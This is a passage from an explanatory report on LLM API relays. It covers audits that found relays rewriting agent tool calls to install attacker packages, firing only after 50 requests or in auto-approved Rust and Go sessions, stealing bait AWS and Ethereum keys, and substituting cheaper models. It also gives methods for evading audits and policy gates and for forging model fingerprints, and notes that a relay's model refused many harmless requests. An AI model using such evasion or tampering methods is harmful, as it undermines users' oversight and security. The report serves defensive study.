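Even a strict sandbox does little about the weaknesses that Luo and colleagues planted. The agent must be able to edit the project, so the sandbox allows the insecure line, and the weakness does its damage when the finished software is in use. A sandbox also can't stop the relay from copying text that the agent sends to the model. Code review is more useful against a planted weakness, but the experiments didn't include it.

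The choice of tasks probably raised some of the rates. Luo and colleagues calculated their Django results from only the 12 of 18 issues where the relay could reliably insert a weakness, so the rate across all 18 might have been lower. APPS exercises are small and self-contained, whereas many companies check real code with security scanners and have a second developer review it. Fu and colleagues used only three tasks, and they describe their 400 hand-written calls as a measuring instrument, not a sample of what attackers do.

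A lower success rate would still be dangerous on a busy relay. If 10,000 sessions pass through it and an altered command works in only one in a hundred, the attacker gains access to 100 machines. The other 9,900 attempts risk exposing the attack, because any user who notices a strange command may report the relay. Conditional delivery reduces that risk by limiting the attack to sessions that nobody is likely to be watching.

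## Auditing relays with bait credentials and sandboxed agents

To find out how many relays attack their customers, Liu and colleagues signed up with 428 of them. They bought access to 28 paid relays on Taobao, on Xianyu (a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods) and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Crosley, working from the paper's full text, describes four stages for each relay:

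1. The researchers registered an account and obtained a key, as any customer would.
2. They connected a sandboxed coding agent to the relay and gave it a random selection of tasks. They had written some of these themselves and took the rest from TerminalBench 2.0, a public collection of command-line tasks. The work involved running shell commands, installing packages and editing files, so it produced the kinds of tool call that a hostile relay would want to alter.
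3. The agent ran every tool call that came back. Monitoring software recorded connections to outside servers, changes to files and unexpected programs.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the runs that the monitoring had flagged, and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

Reading the tool calls without running them would have been safer but less informative. An installation command with two swapped letters in the package name looks ordinary, and the package may be recognizable as malicious only when it runs and contacts an attacker's server. Because this method deliberately runs attackers' commands, the sandbox must contain no real credentials.

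The researchers counted a relay as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. This definition excludes the conversions that relays often make between providers' response formats. It also excludes a relay that sabotages a project by weakening one line of its code, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, which might also have gone undetected by the monitoring.

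The traffic also contained bait: access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding a small sum.

### What the relays did

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a tool call altered to run an attacker's code | 1 | 8 |
| Altered tool calls only when a trigger was met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to later use of an AWS canary | 0 | 17 |
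| Led to the theft of the Ethereum funds | 0 | 1 |

The two relays with triggers are among the eight free relays that altered tool calls. One began altering them only after it had handled 50 requests. The other altered them only in auto-approved sessions where the project appeared to be written in the programming languages Rust or Go. The other rows may overlap too, so adding them up would not give the number of hostile relays. The stolen Ethereum was worth less than $50.

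One paid relay in 28 is 3.6 per cent, but a single case is weak evidence about the true rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is roughly 0.1 to 18 per cent. Eight free relays in 400 is 2 per cent, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent. The audit therefore cannot show whether paid relays are safer than free ones.

The absence of canary use among the 28 paid relays is also weak evidence that they don't steal credentials. If paid relays led to canary use at the same rate as free relays, 4.25 per cent, a group of 28 would still show no cases about 30 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying for access makes the service more stable but doesn't prove that tool calls arrive unchanged.

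The researchers also did not draw relays at random from the whole market, as these intervals assume. Most of the 428 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two templates, sub2api and new-api. The study did not cover relays that companies run for themselves or that admit customers only by invitation. *The Cost of Proxies* calls the 428 a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to have problems. The relays also may not be independent. If several of the eight free relays bought access from the same hostile supplier, one attacker could be responsible for all of those.

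The result is a good reason to distrust free relays and anonymous sellers, but it doesn't give a rate for OpenRouter or a company's own LiteLLM gateway, because the researchers tested neither.

The audit also doesn't show what share of customers are affected, because it counts every relay once, however much traffic it carries. *The Cost of Proxies* mentions a survey in which some Taobao sellers had more than 30,000 repeat purchases. One hostile seller of that size could do more harm than eight small free relays.

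### What a bait credential reveals

To test a relay, an auditor puts a canary credential, such as an AWS key, in a file that the agent will read. The agent's next request carries the key through the relay, and the auditor waits for an alert that someone has used it. Each relay needs its own canary so that the auditor can tell which relay a stolen key passed through. An Ethereum key works similarly, but the alert is a transfer out of the wallet, which anyone can see on the public ledger.

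Bait credentials can expose the theft of secrets, which leaves the traffic unchanged. Among the free relays, the number that led to use of a bait credential was about twice the number that altered tool calls. An audit that checked only tool calls could have missed the more common problem.

An auditor can't tell from a canary key alone who stole it. Liu and colleagues counted a relay if they later traced AWS activity to a key sent through it. The relay's operator could have copied the key, but so could anyone further along the relay chain. Lenhard describes a resale trade with four layers, from merchants who supply accounts to developers who buy the tokens. *The Cost of Proxies* adds that an automated credential scanner or a compromised server beyond the relay could produce the same AWS activity. The evidence shows that someone else used credentials sent through 17 relays, but not that the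 relays' operators stole them. It is similarly uncertain who altered the tool calls and stole the Ethereum.

A customer should stop using the relay in either case, but an honest operator needs to know which supplier is responsible. The operator can send a different canary directly through each supplier. If a thief then uses only one of them, the theft probably happened at the supplier that received it or beyond it.

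A canary that has not been triggered is harder to interpret, because some thieves try stolen keys within seconds but others may hold them for months. An auditor who stops watching after a week would miss a thief who waits longer. Keeping a canary active takes almost no resources, so there is little reason to retire one when the rest of the audit ends.

A relay operator who wants only the conversations won't trigger the bait credentials, and neither will an intruder who only reads a gateway's data. A thief may also want only one kind of credential, so an auditor should plant several kinds. Even then, the absence of an alert shows only that nobody has used those keys so far, and the relay may still have kept everything the customer sent.

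### How many probes an auditor needs

A probe is a test request whose response the auditor checks for tampering. Suppose a relay alters a fraction *p* of responses, choosing them at random and independently. Each probe then has a probability of 1 − *p* of receiving an honest response, and *n* probes all receive honest responses with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of catching the relay at least once is therefore

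1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the relay alters 1 per cent of responses, 100 probes catch it 63 per cent of the time and 300 probes catch it 95 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance needs about 3/*p* probes:

| Share of responses altered | Probes needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

These numbers are manageable for an automated test, but they assume that the relay treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. Conditional delivery breaks this assumption. The probability of tampering then differs from one probe to the next, and the formula becomes

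1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the relay alters the first response, and so on. If no probe meets the trigger, every one of these probabilities is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many probes the auditor sends.

The relay that waited had zero probability of tampering with any of the first 50 requests. If it counted each account's requests separately, an auditor could send 300 probes from 30 new accounts, ten from each, and still miss the tampering. If the relay altered every tool call after the fiftieth request, an auditor who sent all the probes from one account would have caught it on the fifty-first.

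Sending more requests doesn't help an auditor detect the relay that targeted auto-approved Rust and Go sessions unless the requests come from such sessions. Even a million requests from a Python project, or from an agent that asks for confirmation, could return only unaltered responses, though a customer with an auto-approved Rust project might receive an altered command on the first day.

The conditions of a test matter at least as much as its length. Liu and colleagues' agent ran every command automatically and worked on varied tasks, which probably helped them find this relay. To be meaningful, a customer's test should imitate real use. The agent should run commands in a sandbox without asking for approval, work on projects in the customer's usual programming languages, and connect through an account that stays in use for weeks.

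The researchers acknowledge that the relays may have had other triggers that their tasks never set off, so the nine they caught are a minimum for the sample. Crosley quotes them as saying that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign". *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, also argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem, and that workable defences have to suit the incentives of users, relays and providers.

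### An audit that found no injection

About six months after Liu and colleagues published their results, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The study looked for injected content and confirmed none. It also compared the relays' answers, tool permissions and bills with those of the official services.

To look for injection, the researchers asked for code and setup instructions, because a malicious package or download address would be easy to hide in the answers. They planned 50 requests for each combination of relay and model, and sent the same requests to the official providers. Automated screens then searched the answers for package names that closely resembled the expected ones, unfamiliar web addresses, potentially harmful commands and encoded text. Two authors reviewed everything the screens flagged.

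The first round, in early October 2026, produced 1,686 relay responses, and a repeat on 20 October added 1,646. The screens flagged 91 of the 3,332 responses, and the reviewers judged all 91 harmless. Most of the first-round matches were packages that suited the task, well-known example addresses or mistakes by the scanner, which had at first read some punctuation in shell commands as package names. In the second round, the reviewers disagreed about three answers that recommended an optional package for loading a standard teaching dataset. They agreed that these were harmless because the same package had appeared in earlier answers, including one from an official provider.

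From this result, Wu and colleagues calculate that the rate of confirmed injection was at most 0.09 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation uses the probing formula in reverse. If a fraction *p* of responses contained a detectable injection, the chance of finding none in 3,332 would be (1 − *p*)^3332. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^3332 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3332) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09 per cent

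The bound depends on the responses being independent, which is doubtful because each relay answered dozens of similar requests. If a relay never injects code into answers to plain coding questions, 50 clean answers to such questions provide little more information about it than one. The researchers also don't know how many real injections their screens missed. They describe 0.09 per cent as a limit on confirmed findings in their test, not on all malicious content.

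Counting relays instead of responses gives a much looser limit. If a test finds no hostile relay among 20, up to about 14 per cent of all relays could still be hostile, at the same level of confidence, even if the test never misses one. At the rate that Liu and colleagues found, 9 in 428, a random group of 20 relays would contain no injecting relay about 65 per cent of the time. Both results could therefore be right even if the two groups had tested the same market in the same way.

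They did not, and several differences made Wu and colleagues less likely to find an attack:

- **Sample.** They considered only relays that had an English interface and took payment by credit card or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. Liu and colleagues' relays were mostly free and came mainly from Chinese-language sources.
- **Credentials.** Their requests contained no planted secrets. A relay that copied credentials and changed nothing would have passed, and so would one that attacked only after seeing something worth stealing.
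- **Tool execution.** They sent separate questions and ran nothing that came back. A relay that altered commands only in auto-approved agent sessions would not have met its trigger.

A trigger based only on request count is a less likely explanation. The accuracy test added 135 requests, which brought the full plan for each relay and model to 185, so many of the accounts probably passed 50 requests during the study.

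Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rate with those from agent-based audits, for similar reasons. Their result is more relevant to someone who pays an English-language relay by card and reviews the code it returns, while Liu and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer running an unattended agent through a free relay.

### Public monitors and audit tools

Wu and colleagues keep the identities of their 20 relays private, so customers cannot look up a relay in their results, but some websites publish verdicts on named relays. According to a comparison from API Relay Audit, an open-source tool that competes with both sites, hvoy.ai ranks more than 40 relays and cctest.ai offers a one-click test.

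To interpret such a verdict, a customer needs to know how often the test flags honest relays and how often it passes hostile ones. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of hostile relays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 relays are hostile, close to the rate in Liu and colleagues' audit, the test would flag 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 honest relays. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged relays would therefore be honest.

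Such false alarms arose easily in Wu and colleagues' own screening. In the first round, the screens flagged at least one harmless answer at 18 of the 19 relays tested with Claude Opus 5. A site that published those matches without reviewing them would have accused almost every relay in the study.

Monitoring sites rarely seem to publish the validation data and false-alarm rates that a reader would need to treat a score as proof of which model a relay provides. Wu and colleagues found neither in the public descriptions of two such sites, hvoy.ai and LLMTest. A high ranking may still help a customer choose which relays to test.

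BazaarLink, another monitor, publishes more of its results. Its *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports 625 probe runs on 171 relays over 14 days in April. The probes tested for model substitution, not altered commands. Ten relays showed at least one sign of substitution, but only 2 of 149 did under a stricter rule that required repeated observations. Some of the ten may have substituted the model only occasionally, and others may have been false alarms, but the counts alone can't show which.

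The brief's sample is also small, averaging fewer than four runs per relay. A relay that substituted the model in one run out of ten would go undetected across four runs about two-thirds of the time.

BazaarLink's pages on individual relays use a looser rule. Its *llm-api.net probe report*, which covers 16 runs, flags the relay and explains that one occurrence is enough because substitution need not happen every time. This is reasonable if false alarms are extremely rare, but repeated testing gives an honest relay more chances to fail. If, for illustration, each run had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, 16 runs would wrongly flag an honest relay 28 per cent of the time. A rule based on one occurrence therefore needs a published error rate.

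The site withholds a verdict when the evidence is insufficient, warns that old measurements may no longer hold, and publishes its logic and reference data so that others can inspect the method. BazaarLink also discloses that it sells AI access, so it competes with the relays it judges.

API Relay Audit runs on the customer's computer, so the customer doesn't have to enter a relay key on someone else's website. Its developers list 13 kinds of check and say that, of the three services they compare, only theirs looks for altered tool calls. For Claude relays, however, the audit asks the model to repeat an installation command as text and checks whether the command comes back unchanged. This would catch a relay that rewrites every matching piece of text but miss one that alters only real tool calls. Liu and colleagues' test, which runs a working agent in a sandbox, is slower but much closer to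 the actual attack.

According to its documentation, API Relay Audit can raise false alarms because token counts can be noisy, a model may refuse some test questions, and its output about its own identity can be misleading. The tool therefore reports several kinds of evidence for a person to weigh. This is sensible, but it does not replace measured error rates, and Wu and colleagues found that the project's example reports were synthetic and did not come from a comparable sample of real services.

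Customers can partly make up for the missing error rates by running the same tool several times on a direct connection to the provider. Any warning there is a false alarm, because no relay is involved, and customers can discount the same warning when it appears for a relay. These runs don't show how many hostile relays the tool misses. Measuring that would require a relay known to tamper, such as a test relay built by the tool's developers.

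## Testing whether a relay delivers and bills for the promised model

A relay that never alters a command can still cheat its customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The model name in the response doesn't prove which model answered, because the relay can write any name there. Asking the model for its version doesn't prove it either, because a hidden system prompt can make it give a false answer, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

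Researchers have therefore developed black-box tests, which use only the text a relay returns. Most send the same prompts to the relay and the model's official service, then measure how much the answers differ.

### Answers at the edge of a model's knowledge

All large models know common facts, and on very obscure ones a model tends to give a different answer each time. In between are questions that one model answers the same way again and again, sometimes wrongly, while other models answer differently. A test called KBF (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting) uses these questions to recognise a model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, describe three stages:

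1. The auditor has the official model propose obscure numerical facts, asks about each one under slightly different settings, and keeps the questions with stable answers.
2. The auditor asks the official model the remaining questions again and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. From this count the auditor calculates *p*₀, the highest contradiction rate reasonably compatible with it (the one-sided 99 per cent Clopper–Pearson bound).
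3. The auditor sends the questions to the relay and counts *k* mismatches among *n* usable answers.

If the relay serves the right model, each answer should be a mismatch with probability *p*₀ at most. The auditor therefore calculates the chance of getting at least *k* mismatches from an honest relay:

P(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *p*₀

If this chance is below 5 per cent, the relay fails the test. The researchers had 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, and the official model contradicted itself on 4.3 per cent of them, so *p*₀ is about 6.4 per cent. A relay that answered all 681 would fail with roughly 55 or more mismatches, or 8 per cent. On real platforms, the mismatch rate for this model ranged from 4.3 to 47.9 per cent.

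The auditor needs only ordinary paid access to both services. Once the questions exist, testing a relay's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which Fang and colleagues replaced the promised model with one of a similar or lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests of honest services, 16 at first and 28 later, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent. On six relay platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 models on offer. Six of the seven were versions of Claude, and two of the seven were close to the threshold for flagging.

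### Differences in the spread of answers

A model asked to continue a paragraph will write something different each time, but some continuations are more likely than others. Model equality testing checks whether two services produce the same spread of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both services. They measure the similarity *s* of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character. If *y* and *y*′ are official answers to a prompt, and *z* and *z*′ are the relay's answers to it, the test statistic is

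average *s*(*y*, *y*′) + average *s*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average *s*(*y*, *z*)

When both services run the same model, a relay answer resembles an official answer as much as two official answers resemble each other, so the statistic is close to zero. To decide whether a larger value is significant, the auditor pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. The relay fails if fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original.

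This test also needs only text from both services, generated with the same settings. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it typically detected a compressed or watermarked model about 77 per cent of the time. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models.

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one relay answer per prompt (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). The auditor scores that answer by how predictable its words are to a genuine copy of the model, then ranks it among answers the copy generated. If the models match, the ranks across prompts are spread evenly from lowest to highest. The auditor has to run the genuine copy locally, so the test works for open models such as Llama but not for Claude or GPT.

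### Relays that replace only some answers

A relay can also send most requests to the right model and the rest to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test for such mixed traffic. The test prompts the model for random digits or strings, which language models produce with characteristic biases. A classifier marks each answer that would be unusual for the promised model.

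Suppose that the classifier marks 2 per cent of the genuine model's answers, 62 per cent of the substitute's and 20 per cent of the relay's. The estimated share of replaced answers is then

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.30

When another model answered 30 per cent of requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, using 80 requests. It wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of honest streams. The detection average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly closely related ones, because their answers were too alike. Fang and colleagues, who developed a rival test, found that IRIS raised four false alarms in 16 trials without substitution.

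KBF can also detect mixed traffic, but only if a fairly high share of the answers comes from a substitute model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, cheap models had to supply 15 to 34 per cent of answers, depending on the pair, for KBF to reach a 95 per cent detection rate. Substitutes in the same class as the promised model had to supply 22 to 55 per cent.

### Twenty relays compared with the official services

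Wu and colleagues adapted KBF's approach for the 20 relays they had screened for injected code. Ten charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the other ten charged the same or more.

The researchers asked both models and three cheaper ones (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.5-Flash) each of 96 candidate questions three times. They kept questions that the promised model usually answered correctly and at least two of the cheaper models usually missed. The final set for each model had 25 questions about recent events, obscure knowledge and difficult tasks. Each relay answered every question five times, and the official services answered the same questions, usually on the same day. The people who graded the free-form answers could not see which service each answer came from.

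One relay, R01, answered 88 of 125 Opus questions correctly. The official service answered 124:

124/125 − 88/125 = 0.992 − 0.704 = 0.288

If the two services were equally accurate and every answer were independent, a gap this large would appear less than once in a billion tests. But five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so this calculation overstates the certainty. Wu and colleagues repeated it treating each question as a single unit, and found a plausible range for the gap of 12.8 to 46.4 percentage points. In the second round the gap was 26.4 points. R01's customers were clearly getting worse answers than Anthropic's customers, but the figures don't show why.

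The researchers flagged a relay if a gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, or if it was at least 20 points and close to significant. In the first round they flagged 7 of the 10 cheap relays and 2 of the 10 others. A split at least this uneven would arise about 7 per cent of the time if price made no difference (*p* = 0.07). A stricter count flagged 7 cheap relays and 1 other (*p* = 0.02), but the researchers added it after the main comparison missed the usual 5 per cent threshold, so they don't treat it as stronger evidence. Three cheap relays passed, so price is a poor substitute for testing.

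### What changed in the second round

Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days. Nine were flagged both times, 19 passed both times, five were flagged only in the first test and two only in the second. Three of the five had been flagged for gaps below 9 points, which ordinary variation could explain. It is a less likely explanation for the other two, which had larger gaps. R17's gap for Astra, for example, fell from 24 points to 3.

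R02, which charged the official price, changed the other way. In the first round, in early October, its Astra was slightly more accurate than the official one, so a customer who tested it only then would have had no reason to distrust it. In the second round it was 24.8 points behind. Some of its new answers described the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX as future events, though other answers to the same questions were correct. R02 may have begun sending some requests to an older model.

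### How much substitution the test can miss

To find out what the test could detect, the researchers mixed official answers with answers from the cheaper models and ran it 1,000 times on each mixture. These are the results for Astra:

| Model replacing Astra | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
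| GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% flagged | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

Luna is related to Astra and has a later knowledge cutoff, so questions about the news don't distinguish the two. If a quarter of the answers came from Luna, the relay would almost always pass. The real detection rates are probably even lower, because the researchers chose their questions using the same Luna, Haiku and GLM answers they later mixed in.

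A pass is therefore good evidence against complete replacement by one of these three models, but only weak evidence against partial replacement by a closely related model. Some of the 11 relays not flagged in the first round may have substituted another model part of the time.

### Bills for text the customer did not send

A customer can check a relay's bill in two steps. The first is to multiply the tokens it reports by its listed prices. Allowing for the discount on cached input, Lin and colleagues calculate the expected cost as

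(*input* − *cached*) × *input price* + *cached* × *cached price* + *output* × *output price*

Of ten commercial relays tested with this formula on GPT-4o, eight charged the expected amount. One charged 7.6 per cent too much, and another charged $11.09 for usage that should have cost $6.81, or 62.8 per cent too much.

The second step is to check the token counts, because a relay can charge the right price per token for the wrong number of tokens. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and the official services. For one Astra question, OpenAI's service reported 36 input tokens, while R01 and R20 each reported 4,416 and R11 reported 4,418. All three relays listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached.

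Five relays reported at least 4,200 extra input tokens on some requests, and one of them reported about 59,500 extra for Opus. Adding the same long system prompt to every request would produce this pattern, especially the large cached portion, but inflating the counts would too. The customer can't tell which happened, because both the token count and the account balance come from the relay.

R11 did charge for the surplus. The researchers recorded the account balance before and after the second round, and it fell by $1.2011. The expected cost, based on R11's reported tokens and prices, was $1.20107, so a customer who checked only the prices would have found nothing wrong.

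At R11's rates, the 4,418 tokens cost about $0.00092, compared with $0.00005 for the official 36 tokens. The input therefore costs roughly 17 times as much, but still less than a tenth of a cent. The extra cost would matter most to someone who sends many short requests, and less to someone running a coding agent, whose prompts are already long.

The balances of five other relays also matched their reported usage, but none of these relays had a surplus above 4,000 tokens. The remaining four relays with large surpluses didn't provide usable balances, so outsiders can't tell whether they billed for the extra tokens.

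### Tool calls that the customer had disabled

A request can forbid the model to call tools. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls despite this instruction, 24 of them from R11. A fifth relay returned two web-search calls although the request offered no tools. The official services returned no such calls, and neither did any relay in the second round.

The 30 calls named a harmless placeholder tool, and the researchers did not run them. A relay may have dropped the instruction while converting the request to another format, or a model further along the chain may have ignored it. There is no sign of an attack, and the same relays had shown no confirmed code injection. But a customer can't assume that a restriction in the request will reach the model and be followed, so the agent's own software has to enforce it.

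### Two other studies of the market

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 relays used to produce results in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, the study tested eight models on three of these relays, making 24 combinations. It used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to compare the answers to selected prompts with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83 per cent) failed to match the promised model. On two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

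The researchers checked the method on six services of their own, where they knew which model was answering. LLMmap raised false alarms 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Model equality testing raised false alarms 4.67 per cent of the time and missed 18.67 per cent of substitutions.

In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A relay gains little by giving customers a better model, so some of these results may come from confusion between related models, or from a supplier sending requests to whatever model it had available. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the GPT-5 results.

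Passing a fingerprint test doesn't show that a service delivers the quality customers paid for. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.82 per cent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned down to save money.

The study found no link between a service's price and its loss of accuracy (*p* = 0.49), but with only 24 combinations from three sellers, it could easily have missed a real one. This result therefore doesn't contradict the weak association in Wu and colleagues' sample.

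Lin and colleagues' tool, GateScope, tests a wider range of behaviour. They trained classifiers on official answers to 55 questions, using features such as correctness, length and the number of reasoning steps, then asked each of the ten relays every question five times. For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97 per cent of official answers. It recognised at least 89 per cent of answers from five of the nine relays that offered GPT-5, but 71, 48, 35 and 13 per cent from the other four.

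GateScope also holds a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, later changes it and finally asks the model to repeat it. The official GPT-4o passed both final memory checks in all five runs. The model one relay offered as GPT-4o passed the first check once and the second twice. That relay may have used a weaker model or dropped early messages to save tokens. A coding agent connected to it could forget an instruction such as "don't touch the production database" halfway through a job.

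The three studies used different samples and tests, and none selected relays at random, so an average of their failure rates would mean little. All three found that some relays give answers very different from the official ones and that others are hard to distinguish from the official service.

### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch proves that the relay's answers differed from the official ones under the test conditions. That is reason enough for a customer to complain or leave, but it does not identify the model behind the relay.

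Added instructions, rather than a substituted model, are a common explanation for a low score. While preparing their questions, Wu and colleagues removed a sentence telling the model to refuse if it didn't know an answer, and the same Opus model went from 6 correct answers out of 40 to 20. R10, one of the two flagged relays that didn't undercut the official price, wrapped requests in instructions written for a coding program, which might account for its lower score. Another relay's Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. The gap between their scores disappeared when the researchers left out refusals.

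Some tests are much more likely than others to raise false alarms when prompts or settings change a genuine model's answers. Fang and colleagues gave five genuine models the kind of role prompts, background documents and temperature settings that a business might use. In 30 trials, model equality testing raised 29 false alarms, IRIS raised six and KBF raised none. Fang and colleagues also developed KBF, but the result for model equality testing makes sense because that test looks for any difference in the text. Caching can also cause false alarms. If a relay saves an answer from the right model and returns it repeatedly, the answers will vary less than they should.

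A relay can pass a test without delivering the promised model to its users. If it recognises the test, it can send those requests to the genuine model, so questions that look like ordinary use are more reliable tests than requests for random digits. Fingerprints can also be forged. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a system whose developers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

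A relay that serves the right model can still steal secrets or alter tool calls, so customers also need to test it with bait credentials and a sandboxed agent.

### When a sudden change could mean a takeover

These tests are most useful for security when a customer repeats them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to do this. At its least random setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, though, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so the customer records how often each word appears and later checks whether the proportions have shifted.

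This method works without the official service or access to the model's internals. Hourly checks of an inexpensive model would cost about $0.52 a year. The method can show that something has changed since the first measurement, but not whether the relay was serving the right model to begin with.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice that the host had replaced an older Mistral model. Faults can also cause changes. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents that year in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

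A change by itself is therefore weak evidence of a takeover. It is more suspicious if the official service, tested at the same time, hasn't changed and the operator can't explain the difference. A simultaneous change in several models from different providers would point to the relay, since the providers are unlikely to have updated them all at once. A sudden token surplus, or tool calls that appear even though they are disabled, would also point to the relay, because someone could have inserted another server or new instructions into the path.

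R02's decline between the two rounds meets the first of these conditions, because the official Astra remained accurate. The relay's operator may have switched to a cheaper supplier, the supplier may have changed models, or an intruder may have redirected the traffic. Only the operator could find out which happened, and until it does, customers should treat any credentials they have sent through the relay as exposed.

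None of these studies included a relay known to have been taken over, so nobody has measured how often these tests would detect a takeover. The tests would miss a takeover that left the answers and token counts unchanged.

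## Checks on the user's machine before a tool call runs

An audit shows only how a relay behaved during the audit. A check on the user's machine examines every tool call as it arrives, so an attacker can't get past it just by waiting until after the first 50 requests to start tampering.

A check on the user's machine can assess what a tool call would do, but not where it came from. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent can't tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. The check may therefore miss an altered command that looks harmless, or flag a suspicious-looking one that the model really wrote. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* makes the same distinction between inspecting a call and verifying it.

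Liu and colleagues tested three controls that users can install without a provider's help:

| Control | What it takes in | How it decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | The shell command in a tool call | Looks up domains and package names in approved lists | Permission to run, or a block |
| Anomaly scoring | The content of a tool call | Scores features such as risky shell patterns | A flag on unusual calls |
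| Append-only log | The request, the response, the relay's address and details of the TLS connection | Makes no decision | A permanent entry, with a hash of the raw response |

### Comparing commands with approved lists

Suppose a relay has changed "pip install requests" to "pip install reqeusts". A policy gate would handle the altered call like this:

1. The agent receives the call and passes it to the gate before running it.
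2. The gate picks out every domain the command downloads from and every package it installs. Here it finds one package, reqeusts.
3. The gate looks for that name in a list of approved packages on the user's machine.
4. The name is missing, so the gate blocks the command.

The gate stops this attack only if it has a list of packages as well as domains, because the attack doesn't change the download address. Crosley points out that the paper is inconsistent, since one section describes a gate that checks only domains, while the gate in the experiment checked both.

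The researchers tested the gate on 1,000 harmless commands, 500 plain payload injections and 500 dependency-targeted ones. It blocked every injection and 1.0 per cent of the harmless commands. All the false alarms were installer downloads from mirrors (copies of a download site) not on the list.

These samples came from the researchers' own scripts, not from real traffic. The perfect score shows that the gate works on the kinds of command it was built to recognise, but not what share of real attacks it would stop. The false-alarm rate may also differ for a developer whose work needs many unusual downloads.

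In a further test, an attacker who knew the gate's rules got past it every time. The attacker could either host the malicious program on an approved domain or place a script on the developer's machine in advance and later run it with an ordinary-looking command. The first method is hard to prevent because many developers need to approve sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish files. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest control users can deploy immediately, but they see it only as a coarse filter for obvious attacks.

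### Installing a gate so that it really blocks

Claude Code users can block tool calls with a PreToolUse hook, a program that runs before each call. Crosley warns that a faulty hook may let every call through. The hook blocks a call only if it returns error code 2 or an explicit refusal. If it crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues with its normal permission process, and in an auto-approved session the command runs. A mistyped file path in the settings disables the hook without a warning.

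The hook should therefore refuse any command it can't interpret, which engineers call failing closed. Users should also test it after every change to the settings, for example by asking the agent to download a harmless file from a domain that isn't on the allowlist and checking that the hook blocks it.

### Scoring unusual calls

Anomaly scoring software checks tool calls for features that are common in attacks, so it doesn't need a list of approved items. These features include risky combinations of shell commands and high-entropy text, which looks random. Disguised programs often have high entropy because their authors have encoded them. The user chooses how unusual a call must look before the software flags it.

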